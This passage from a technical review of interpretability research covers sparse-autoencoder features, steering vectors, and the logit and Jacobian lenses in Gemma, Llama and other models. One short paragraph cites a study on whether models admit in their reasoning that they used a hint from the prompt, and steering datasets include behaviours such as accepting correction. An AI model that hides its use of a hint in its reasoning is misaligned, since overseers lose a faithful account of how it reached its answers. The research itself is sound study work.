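Single directions show no such gap. If anything, they are more common among pointer-like features, which have three cases where the value-like rate would predict fewer than one. Three cases are too few to support a conclusion, and two of them may be the same feature, since both come from the Matryoshka SAE and their sets, Word Content and PrOntoQA, share eight features. So these counts don't support the idea that facts have single output directions while operations lack them.

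The researchers suggest why even a feature for France might affect the output in several ways. Removing it might make other countries such as Japan more likely in one phrasing, while in another it might affect words associated with a language or change the grammar of the continuation. This example is illustrative and was not measured.

The analysis found no single directions in the 57 Token Translation selections, although "answer in German" could in principle have one. The task may be poorly suited to finding it because each family has its own fixed pair of languages. A feature active across nearly all families presumably has to work for several target languages, and a push toward German words would help in some families and hurt in others.

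### Whether selection explains the difference

Value-like features could look more orderly simply because they are active in a narrower range of prompts. If a feature is active in 90% of a task's prompts, those prompts will cover nearly all of the task's answers, whereas a feature for France may be active mainly on French cities, where the answer is usually "France". The calculation with different numbers of targets showed that fewer targets make a low-dimensional label more likely, even if the features follow the same rule.

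The 90% rule may also favour dense features, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Most SAE features are active on a much smaller fraction of text. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense features in the same model, Gemma 2 2B, using a different set of SAEs. To check whether these features are an accident of training, they removed the directions that the features span and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features, so the model's activations seem to contain information that is relevant almost everywhere.

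Some dense features carry information unrelated to copying. One kind tracks how far a token is from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. Another kind, in the middle layers, seems to track the current topic. Two layer 12 features with nearly opposite directions separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

Sun and colleagues tested such pairs by steering the model toward one feature or the other. A second language model then judged which feature's earlier examples the continuation resembled. For three pairs in layer 12, the judge was unsure in 3% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% to 76% when they came from other texts. The same feature apparently promotes different content in different texts, so its logit effects could well be diffuse even though it doesn't copy anything.

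Hoang and colleagues do not report how often the pointer-like features activate in ordinary text, so it is unknown how many are of this kind. A feature could be active on 90% of random-word prompts and almost nowhere else. Dense features are also poorly understood. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of them and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparser features.

The control sets from the ablations offer a partial check. They contain features that are active about as often but matter less for the task. If FEGA also labelled most of them diffuse or undefined, frequent activity would be enough to explain the pattern. A more direct comparison would use a mask to choose the copying features too, selecting those that change which word the model copies when their activations are moved from one prompt to another.

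### Whether the effects follow the target

Hoang and colleagues attribute the diffuse effects to the changing target, as in the apple and car example. The results are consistent with this, but FEGA only compares the logit changes with one another. It doesn't use the target token or check which word's logit rose.

Suppose one feature raises the correct word's score by 1 in each of 64 prompts with different answers. A second feature raises an irrelevant word's score by 1 in each prompt, with a different word every time. Both features have a mean cosine of 0 and FEGA gives them the same label, although only the first helps with copying.

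The joint ablations show that the selected sets help the model answer correctly, but not how each feature contributes. Accuracy can fall because removing the features lowers the right word's score or raises a wrong word's score. The drop can also come from only a few of the features, while the rest do nothing useful.

The data for a better test already exist. For each prompt, one could look up how much removing the feature changed the target's logit compared with the average logit. One could also compare effects in prompts from different families that have the same answer. If a feature's effect follows the target, those effects should be more alike than effects in prompts with different answers.

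The results also leave open whether different copying features agree with one another within a prompt.

### One layer of one model

Hoang and colleagues list several limits. All the results come from one layer of one small model and from dictionaries of one size. A larger model might organise its features differently and need a different SAE to separate them. The prompts are artificial and designed to separate copying from factual recall, whereas ordinary writing often needs both at once. Each label describes at most 64 prompts and could change with different prompts.

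The logits combine the effects of every later layer, so a feature might have a simple, low-dimensional effect a layer or two after its write that then spreads into many directions by the end of the model. Repeating the analysis at successive layers would show where the effect spreads. For a copying feature, this might be at the attention head that retrieves the word.

### Steering with a fixed vector

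Hoang and colleagues conclude that fixed vectors may not be enough to control operations such as copying, and that steering may need to adapt to the prompt. This warning is reasonable for anyone who expects a vector to promote the same words in every prompt. But a pointer-like feature is itself a fixed direction, and the ablations show that sets of such features support these tasks. A vector could therefore be working properly even if its effect on the logits changes from prompt to prompt.

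Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the model's internal record of one part of the state while leaving the written text alone. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits. The edit was reliable because its effect on the output depended on the prompt. When they kept the altered state and changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match.

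FEGA also removes a feature where it is already active and at its natural strength, whereas steering often adds a vector where the feature is inactive and at a much greater strength. In a separate experiment with function vectors, Shih and colleagues found that the vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural change in activations in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. Vectors of natural size had almost no effect. FEGA's results therefore may not hold for vectors this large, and direct tests of steering are better evidence.

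Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran such a test on 40 datasets, most of them about behaviours such as accepting correction or admitting to being an AI. Each prompt x has an answer y⁺ that shows the behaviour and an answer y⁻ that does not. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations at the two answers:

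v = mean of (a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻))

They added λv to the residual stream for values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured

m = logit of y⁺ − logit of y⁻

If the vector works on a prompt, m rises with λ. In several datasets, m fell as λ increased for almost half the prompts. Averages over a whole dataset hide this, because a vector can have a positive effect on average while pushing the output the wrong way on many prompts.

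The design of the datasets makes this relevant to copying. The answers are usually "A" and "B" or "Yes" and "No", and the researchers randomised which one showed the behaviour, so the token to promote changed from prompt to prompt. A vector that only pushed toward "A" would help in half the prompts and hurt in the other half.

Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind, even though they had balanced the examples used to build the vectors. Models were easier to steer when the desired answer was a particular letter or word, and the preferred letter differed between datasets. These biases explained much of the variation between prompts in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

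The vectors usually still worked when the researchers added instructions encouraging or discouraging the behaviour, but less well on average. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is awkward because people mostly want to steer a model toward things it doesn't already do.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurement on 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering moved the output the wrong way on about a third of the prompts, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Some vectors built for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt were nearly perpendicular, with cosines as low as 0.07, yet they performed about equally well on average. As with Nadaf's function vectors, different directions inside the model can produce similar results.

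Steering was more reliable where the activations for the two answers were well separated along the vector. The longer thesis version, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes failures to behaviours that a single straight line represents poorly. This explanation fits the correlations, but later layers that respond differently to the same vector could also cause some of the failures. The experiments don't separate these two causes.

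In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) give a more specific explanation for reversed effects. They built a vector from the average difference between a model's activations on correct and incorrect answers, then added it to Gemma-3-4B on questions about social bias and safety. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already gave more probability, even when that answer was wrong.

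The vector seems to strengthen whichever outputs the model already makes most likely, roughly the opposite of what an entropy neuron does. Its effect is consistent relative to the model's existing predictions, but no fixed list of tokens or label such as "correct" describes it. Yu and colleagues ran this steering test on only one model, so the rule may not hold generally.

Other vectors do seem to push toward fixed words. Shih and colleagues kept a task the same but changed which output label stood for which answer. Without steering, the models followed the new labels. The vector's effect did not reverse to match the new labels, and part of it still favoured the original word.

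Increasing the steering strength does not reliably help when a prompt responds poorly to steering. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of the prompts showed no meaningful shift at standard strengths. A multiplier of 8 almost always moved the logits, but often made the text incoherent or off topic. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on 512 arithmetic reasoning problems. Steering corrected some wrong answers but also turned some correct answers wrong, and intervening at more positions mainly increased the number it turned wrong.

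A steering vector's effect also depends on the purpose of the text. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors for writing-style traits and found that they had much weaker effects when moved to summaries and emails. Traits that shape the whole text were the easiest to steer.

A direction that detects a property also does not necessarily work for steering it. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) examined whether models admit in their reasoning that they used a hint in the prompt. Across four kinds of hint, a probe's accuracy at detecting the admission was unrelated to how well steering could change it.

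Most of this work studies broad behaviours rather than copying, and most of it uses averaged vectors rather than SAE features. With SAE features, the choice of feature makes a large difference. Arad and colleagues compared features whose top logit-lens tokens match the text that activates them with features whose top tokens match what the model writes under steering. The second kind steered significantly better. The first kind was relatively ineffective, even when the features looked relevant to the concept.

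## Reading a feature through the unembedding matrix

The logit lens gives a list of top tokens for every decoder direction. For some features, the list is a good summary of what they do. For others, it contains unrelated fragments, or the words that activate the feature instead of the words the feature makes more likely. Most work on telling these cases apart uses Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models.

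### Which features have a coherent word list

Liu and Deng classify features from their weights alone, without running the model on any text. They project each feature onto four parts of the model:

- its encoder weights onto the token embeddings, to find the tokens that should activate it
- its decoder direction onto the unembedding matrix, to find the tokens it should promote
- its decoder direction onto the next layer's query weights, to find how it changes where its own position attends
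- its decoder direction onto the next layer's key weights, to find how it changes the attention its position receives from later ones

The projection onto the unembedding matrix is the logit lens. To decide whether its top tokens belong together, the researchers use three tests:

1. **Spelling.** The top ten tokens should be similar as strings, judged by how many single-character edits turn one into another. For example, "http" and "https" are one edit apart.
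2. **Meaning.** The embeddings of these ten tokens should have a high average cosine.
3. **Concentration.** After a softmax over the top 100 scores, the entropy should be low, which means that very few tokens dominate.

A feature has to pass all three tests. The scores have no natural dividing line, so Liu and Deng set each cutoff at that score's median in one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Averaged over all layers, 24.0% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B.

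These rates depend heavily on the cutoffs. About 50% passed when each test's cutoff was loose enough for three quarters of that layer's features to meet it, and about 10% passed when it was strict enough that only a quarter would. The pattern across layers hardly changed, so it is more reliable than the rates themselves.

A language model given only each feature's top five tokens matched the classification about 91% of the time. The check included only features that had passed all three tests or failed all three, so it left out borderline cases.

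The concentration test excludes some features that are easy to describe. Its entropy cutoffs are 0.61 nats in Gemma-2-2B and 0.55 in Gemma-2-9B. A feature that promoted two words equally and nothing else would have an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, and fail. A feature that promoted a hundred French words equally would have an entropy of 4.6 and also fail, although "promotes French words" would describe it well. Sun and colleagues found features near the end of Gemma-2-2B that promote or suppress tokens with the same first letter. Such tokens may have little else in common, so these features could fail the tests for spelling and meaning.

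A coherent list can also be ambiguous. *Sparse Readout Prism* points out that every sense of "bug" shares one row of the unembedding matrix. A high score for "bug" therefore doesn't show whether the feature concerns software or insects.

### Words that activate a feature and words it promotes

In both Gemma models, the pass rate is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again toward the end. In Llama-3.1-8B it starts near zero and climbs to over 50% in the last layer.

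Liu and Deng attribute the difference to the embeddings. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, while Llama-3.1-8B uses a separate matrix for each. Suppose an early feature detects the word "ice" and writes a vector close to that word's embedding. In Gemma, the logit lens will list "ice" as a word the feature promotes. In Llama, the logit lens gives no coherent list for the same kind of feature, but projecting the feature's encoder weights onto the embeddings reveals the word. Llama's pass rate under this second projection is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. A coherent list from an early Gemma layer may therefore describe what a feature detects rather than what it makes the model write.

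Arad and colleagues measured the two roles separately on 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Both of their scores start from a feature's twenty top logit-lens tokens. For the input score, they took 20 to 100 texts that strongly activate the feature and found the token with the highest activation in each:

input score = share of these tokens that are among the feature's top twenty

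For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without strongly amplifying the feature. In each run they found whichever of the twenty tokens ranked highest in the model's output. If r is its rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary, then

P = (1 − r/V) p

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without

In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third this was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. The "primary" feature that made the model write "school" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. A feature in layer 22 whose top tokens are forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

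A few features score highly on both, and these often make the model write a word that commonly follows their top token. One has forms of "contact" at the top of its list but made the model write "lenses", which appears further down. So even when a feature has a high output score, its top token may not be the word it promotes most in practice.

The output score is poorly suited to finding copying features. The prompt "In my experience," contains no word that the model needs to copy, so a feature that makes a later head retrieve an earlier word could score near zero even if it is important in other prompts.

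The score helps in choosing features for steering. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, rates whether the steered model's text expresses the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The table gives results for two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues' own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
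| Same run, only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but they get that figure by comparing their filtered result with the published one. In their own run, filtering raised the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The filtered averages also seem to leave out the concepts whose features scored poorly, while the scores for other methods cover every concept.

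*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selects features by how much they change the model's next-token distribution. Features selected this way had steering scores 52.5% higher on average than features selected by output score. Among the features that steered best, the more interpretable ones did not steer better.

### Removing a feature that has a coherent list

To test whether the listed words predict a real effect, Liu and Deng ablated 100 features per layer, each of which had passed all three tests. They used the text that activates each feature most, cut off at the token where its activation peaks, and measured how much the logit of the feature's top token changed. For comparison, they also ablated a second feature that had failed all three tests. It came from the same layer, was active at the same token and had a decoder direction of almost the same length.

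They did this in eight layers each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Depending on the layer, the median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for features with a coherent list and 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched features. The feature with the coherent list had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. The largest median, 7.1, came from layer 40 of Gemma's 42, after which little computation remains that can alter the effect.

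The comparison is somewhat biased against the matched features, because there is no reason to expect them to affect another feature's top token. Liu and Deng therefore also measured the change in the whole next-token distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. The medians were 0.016 to 0.38 for features with coherent lists and at most 0.005 for the matched features, so the matched features had little effect on any tokens.

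Some of the gap may also come from the matched features being only weakly active. The researchers chose each text because it activates the first feature as strongly as possible, while the matched feature only had to be active. The two decoder directions had similar lengths, but the activations that multiply them could be very different.

The ablations show that a coherent list usually identifies a token that the feature strongly affects when the feature is most active. They do not test whether this effect is consistent across texts, since each feature appeared in only one.

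### Features that act by changing attention

A feature without a coherent list may do its work through the next attention layer. For each head in that layer, Liu and Deng computed how strongly feature i, acting as a query, would match feature j, acting as a key:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √m

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the two decoder directions, normalized and multiplied by the head's query and key weights respectively, and m is the number of entries in each. A softmax over all the keys turns these scores into simulated attention weights. The researchers call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten largest attention weights add up to more than 95%. They call a feature a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten largest attention weights it receives average more than 25%.

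| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

These percentages are rough. In the simulation, every feature in the dictionary competes for attention at once, but a real text activates only a few hundred. Llama's dictionary is twice as large, so its features face more competition, which may partly explain its lower figures. The method also misses features that affect attention more than one layer later.

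Ablation gives firmer evidence. Removing a query specialist typically changed its position's attention pattern about 100 times as much as removing a matched feature did. For key hubs, the factor was between 9 and 37, but the absolute effect was small, with a median change of less than 0.003 in the average attention from later positions. As in the previous ablations, the researchers matched features by the length of their decoder direction but not by their activation.

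This experiment measured attention, not logits, so it doesn't show which words became more likely. But query specialists may be copying features of the kind described earlier, which direct a later head to the word to copy.

Features cannot be sorted neatly into those that promote words and those that steer attention. In the Gemma models, features without a coherent word list tend to have higher attention scores than those with one, but the two groups' scores overlap substantially. In the first layers of Llama, features that recognise particular tokens can have higher attention scores than the rest. A feature's word list can therefore be accurate but leave out much of what the feature does.

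Like entropy neurons, some SAE features write mostly into directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. Sun and colleagues found such features among the dense ones in Gemma 2 2B. Their top tokens are usually uninterpretable tokens that the model hardly learned to use in training. Some of these features changed the entropy of the model's predictions much more than random features did, but others did not, so uninterpretable top tokens are not evidence for or against a hidden role.

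### Describing a feature by its outputs

Automated methods usually describe a feature by showing a language model texts that activate it. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues compared this approach with two methods based on outputs in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). One gives the language model the feature's highest and lowest logit-lens tokens. The other amplifies the feature in 32 random texts, averages the change in each token's logit over all positions, and uses the tokens whose logits changed most.

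Each description went through two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five had a higher average activation. The output test used three sets of texts, one generated while amplifying the feature and the other two while amplifying random features. A language model then had to pick the set that matched the description, which it would do a third of the time by chance.

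For residual-stream features in Gemma-2-2B, descriptions based on activating texts passed the output test 49% of the time, and descriptions based on outputs passed 55% to 57% of the time. Combining both kinds of evidence raised the pass rate to about 66%. Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, and combining the evidence improved results there too. Overall, the combined descriptions beat the best single method in Gemma by 6 to 10 percentage points, so each kind of evidence provides information the other lacks.

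The researchers also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand, using the logit lens for the output descriptions. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input one, and for another 23% the two made sense only when combined. For example, one feature activates in sentences about business competition and promotes the idea of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

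*Circuit Insights* (2025) gives another example, a feature that activates on "on" and certain verbs but mainly makes the model write phrases like "the basis of". In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to describe features in five layers of Gemma-2-2B, testing and revising each description up to ten times. For 70.7% of the features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, the two meanings were not equivalent. They illustrate this with a feature that activates on "cat" and promotes "cute" and "lovely".

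The words a feature promotes can still help find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that no text in a large collection had activated and built about 1,600 prompts for each from its output words and descriptions. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features but only 9% of the features trained on MLP outputs. Most of the successful prompts contained just one word after the usual start marker.

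These methods all assign each feature a single output description, which suits a feature with a consistent effect. Averaging logit changes over random texts would mostly hide an effect that depends on the target, as in the apple and car example. Liu and colleagues instead intervene in texts that activate the feature, but they also summarise the results as a single meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that their output-based methods may struggle with features that are hard to put into words, such as positional features.

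### Features for a single token

The logit lens should work best for a feature that concerns only one word. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* searched 3.9 million features from six models for single-token features, which activate on one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". These features are rare. GPT-2 small has 364 among about 295,000 features, and 331 of them are in the first layer. For 89% of single-token features, the top logit-lens token was also the token that activated the feature most, compared with 12% of other features.

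A feature that is active on "triangle" and promotes "triangle" makes the model more likely to repeat the word it has just read, which is rarely the right prediction, so this match does not mean that the features help predict the next word. At least in early layers, these features resemble the input features that Arad and colleagues describe.

The study also reports that single-token features lie 4.7 times closer together in decoder space than other features do. This figure is the ratio of two average cosines between decoder directions in the first layer of GPT-2 small, 0.103 for pairs of single-token features and 0.022 for pairs of other features. Both cosines are close to zero and correspond to angles of 84 and 89 degrees. In the apple and car example, a cosine of 0.103 would mean that the shared push is only about a third as long as the push toward each word.

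So these features are of the same kind, but their directions are nearly perpendicular, as one would expect if each represents a different word. The small component they share may come from their tokens' embeddings rather than from a common role. The features' decoder directions have an average cosine of 0.67 with those embeddings, which may themselves share a component.

For the ablations, the researchers instead chose features whose decoder direction was unusually closely aligned with one token's embedding. They removed each feature wherever it was active in ordinary web text and measured the change in that token's logit. They did this in every layer for seven combinations of model and SAE, for a total of 208 layer conditions. In 178 of them, the logit fell significantly more than when they removed other features with similar activations.

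| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Median drop in the logit | Token kept its approximate rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 0.005 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 0.003 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 0.027 | 68% |
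| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 0.374 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 0.003 | 96% |

The selection method would produce some drop in the token's logit anyway. In Gemma 2, the embedding and unembedding matrices are the same, so a direction aligned with a token's embedding directly raises that token's logit. To check this, the researchers compared the single-token features with the other features they could find that were most closely aligned with the same token. The single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine layers, but close matches were scarce. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the comparison features lowered the logit by 1.32 on average and the single-token features by 1.91, so alignment could explain much of the effect there.

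Most of the median drops are also tiny. In Gemma-2-9B the median drop was 0.006, while Liu and Deng found medians of 0.8 to 7.1 in the same model. They measured each feature where it was most active, whereas the single-token study averaged over every position where the feature was active. This probably explains much of the gap, although the two studies also selected features differently. A word list can therefore correctly show which token a feature promotes but mislead readers about how much the feature matters in ordinary text.

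### Why the choice of SAE matters

The last column of the table gives the share of features whose token kept roughly the same rank in that layer's logit lens after the ablation. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* interprets the high shares for Llama Scope as a sign of redundancy, meaning that other features make up for the missing one. But Llama-3.1-8B also had by far the largest median drop in the logit. A token well ahead of the others can keep its rank even if its logit drops a lot, so rank alone may exaggerate the redundancy. The Llama Scope SAEs also appear only with Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the SAE from that of the model.

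Comparisons within one model are more informative. In 627 cases across the two smaller Gemma models, Gemma Scope and a BatchTopK SAE both had a feature for the same token in the same layer. Removing the BatchTopK feature moved the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for the Gemma Scope feature.

Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which keeps any activation above a learned threshold, while BatchTopK limits the number of active features. To isolate this difference, the researchers compared JumpReLU with TopK, a close relative of BatchTopK, in one layer and with dictionaries of the same size. This time the JumpReLU features had the larger effect, 311 places compared with 200 for TopK. The researchers conclude that the activation function alone does not explain the difference between families, and suggest that other aspects of training, such as the data and the length of the decoder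 directions, may also contribute. The activation function could still matter more in other layers, which this test did not cover.

In TopK SAEs, the effect of removing a single-token feature also depends on how many features can be active at once. Removing one lowered its token's logit by an average of 0.152 when the SAE could use 25 features per token, but by only 0.036 when it could use 100, presumably because more features contributed to that logit. JumpReLU SAEs showed no such trend.

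The effect of removing a feature depends more on the choice of SAE for some tokens than for others. For tokens from code and mathematics, removing the feature disturbed a similar number of later layers for both SAEs in 93% of matched cases, compared with only 29% for function words. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, both SAEs have a feature whose target token is "al", as in "et al." Removing it lowered the logit of "al" by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK.

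## The Jacobian lens and effects averaged over contexts

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to a feature's direction as if every layer represented words in the same coordinates as the last one. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates what the later layers will do to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the method. The matrix is an average over a thousand texts, so the lens still gives each feature a single list of words. This average can hide the variation across contexts that one would expect from a copying feature.

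### How the lens works

A small change to the residual stream at one layer and position alters the final residual stream at that position and all later ones. The Jacobian describes this change to first order, as in Hernandez and colleagues' relation maps. They averaged it over eight subjects of one relation, whereas Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 ordinary texts of 128 tokens each:

J(ℓ) = mean of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

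Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t. The mean runs over texts, over positions t, and over positions t′ at or after t. The reading is then

lens(h(ℓ)) = U N(J(ℓ) h(ℓ))

If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. For their main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers computed the Jacobians only up to the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the word lists noisier.

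The lens also works on a feature's decoder direction d. Multiplying d by the average Jacobian gives the same result as multiplying it by each Jacobian and then averaging, so J(ℓ)d is the feature's average first-order effect. One can also start from a token. If u is the token's row of U, its lens vector is

v = J(ℓ)ᵀ (g ⊙ u)

and, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes it out, the token's score is v · h / σ(J(ℓ)h). The denominator is the same for every token, so the ranking depends only on the dot products. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds that v is the direction that raises the token's score fastest on average, to first order.

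These Jacobians include the effects of changes in attention. If a direction makes a later head attend more to "apple", the resulting rise in the logit for "apple" counts toward the average. But unlike FEGA, the lens measures the effect of a tiny change to the activations on ordinary text, where most features are usually inactive.

### Where the two lenses agree

Gurnee and colleagues number Sonnet 4.5's layers from 0 to 100, so a layer's number gives its depth as a percentage. Up to about layer 33, neither the Jacobian lens nor the logit lens gives meaningful words, and their vectors for the same token are nearly perpendicular. Between layers 38 and 58, the cosine between these vectors climbs from near zero to about 0.7, but the lenses' top words still rarely match. On one prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed only unrelated fragments such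 as "valea" before layer 58, but it also showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers. The readings converge between layers 62 and 92, and in the last few layers both lenses show the word the model is about to write.

The gap can be smaller in other models. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked in Minerva-7B for suppressed tokens, which a lens can detect inside the model but the model does not write. Between 35% and 61% depth, the Jacobian lens found 23 and the logit lens found 20. On a question about the Mona Lisa, the Jacobian lens listed rival painters at 16% depth, where the logit lens listed nothing related. From 64% depth onward, the two lenses gave almost identical readings.

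Gurnee and colleagues also built six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known concept on the way to its answer. The Jacobian lens found this concept more reliably than the logit lens on all six, though by only a modest margin on two. On questions that need two steps of reasoning, removing the concept's Jacobian-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing its logit-lens direction. The Jacobian lens was worse at predicting the model's next token through most of the network, which is unsurprising because the words a direction promotes across many texts need not include the next word in a particular text.

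Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic asked to review the work, argues in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that most of the lens's measured advantage comes from counting effects on later positions. Versions that counted only effects on the current position were only mildly better than the logit lens. If he is right, correcting for the change of coordinates between layers explains less of the improvement than one would expect from the formula. Gurnee and colleagues say, however, that even the restricted version gives better readings in earlier layers.

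### What averaging keeps and what it weakens

A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to say a word when a direction is present and how the model uses that direction in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over many contexts to isolate the general tendency. For a copying feature, however, the answer comes from the part that depends on the prompt.

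A calculation with invented numbers, which does not come from their study, shows how much of it survives. Suppose a feature promotes one of T targets in each context. The targets are equally frequent and perpendicular to one another, and the feature raises the current one by 1. It also has a shared push of length 0.2 in every context, perpendicular to all the targets. As in the apple and car example, averaging leaves the shared push at its full length but shrinks each target's gain to 1/T. Together these T gains have length

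√(T × 1/T²) = 1/√T

| Different targets, T | Average gain of each target | Length of the target-specific part | Length of the shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

With 100 targets, averaging over contexts shrinks the target-specific part to a tenth of its length in any one context, leaving it half as long as the shared push. If the shared push raises 100 other words equally, each gains 0.02, twice the average gain of any target. The lens would list these words first, even though in each context the target gains 50 times as much as any of them.

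The cosine between the feature's effects on two different targets would be about 0.04, far too low for FEGA to find a single direction. So a clear word list from the Jacobian lens is not evidence that a feature has a consistent effect. Real averages could weaken the target-specific part further, because they include text with nothing to copy and positions long after the copied word.

The calculation also assumes effects of equal size. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that a small share of position pairs in Qwen3-8B accounts for most of the Jacobians' total squared size, so a few strong effects can dominate the average. When they rebuilt the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, known intermediate concepts appeared among the top ten words at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position, up from 18.7. Keeping only the strongest 1% reduced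 the figure to 16.5, so some of the weaker pairs also carry useful information.

The Jacobian lens needs few texts. Ten were enough for it to beat the logit lens in Gurnee and colleagues' tests, and Nanda considers a lens built from just one respectable. But a text of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs of positions to average over, so even a lens built from one text doesn't measure the effect in a single context.

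### Which directions survive the average

In October, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out what makes a direction prominent in the averaged matrix. For a direction v of length 1, they split the length of its average effect into three factors:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

- The magnitude a(v) is the average length of the effect over contexts and later positions. It is large if the effect grows from layer to layer and persists along the text.
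- The lag coherence ρ_τ(v) is the share of that length that remains after averaging over later positions within each context. It is 1 if the effect points the same way at all of them.
- The context coherence ρ_c(v) is the share of the remaining length that survives averaging over contexts.

The equation is true by definition because the intermediate terms cancel, but it is still useful for studying consistency. In the example with 100 targets and no shared push, context coherence would be 0.1. If all the effects have the same length and there are many contexts, context coherence is roughly the square root of FEGA's mean cosine, so FEGA's threshold of 0.80 corresponds to about 0.89. This correspondence is only approximate in practice because FEGA measures logits at one position, while Ostrow and colleagues measure the final residual stream at later positions.

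To test whether the factors predict the lens's results, the researchers trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences. Three hidden states, each moving around its own ring, determined the tokens, and the model received information about the states only some of the time. In one experiment, the states differed in how long they persisted before jumping to a random place, which changes the magnitude. In another, they moved 0, 2 or 4 places per step around a ring of eight. A state that moves 4 places lands on the opposite side at every step, so it pushes the predictions in alternating directions and its effects cancel across positions. The lens ranked the states in the predicted order in both experiments, except in the second layer of one training run.

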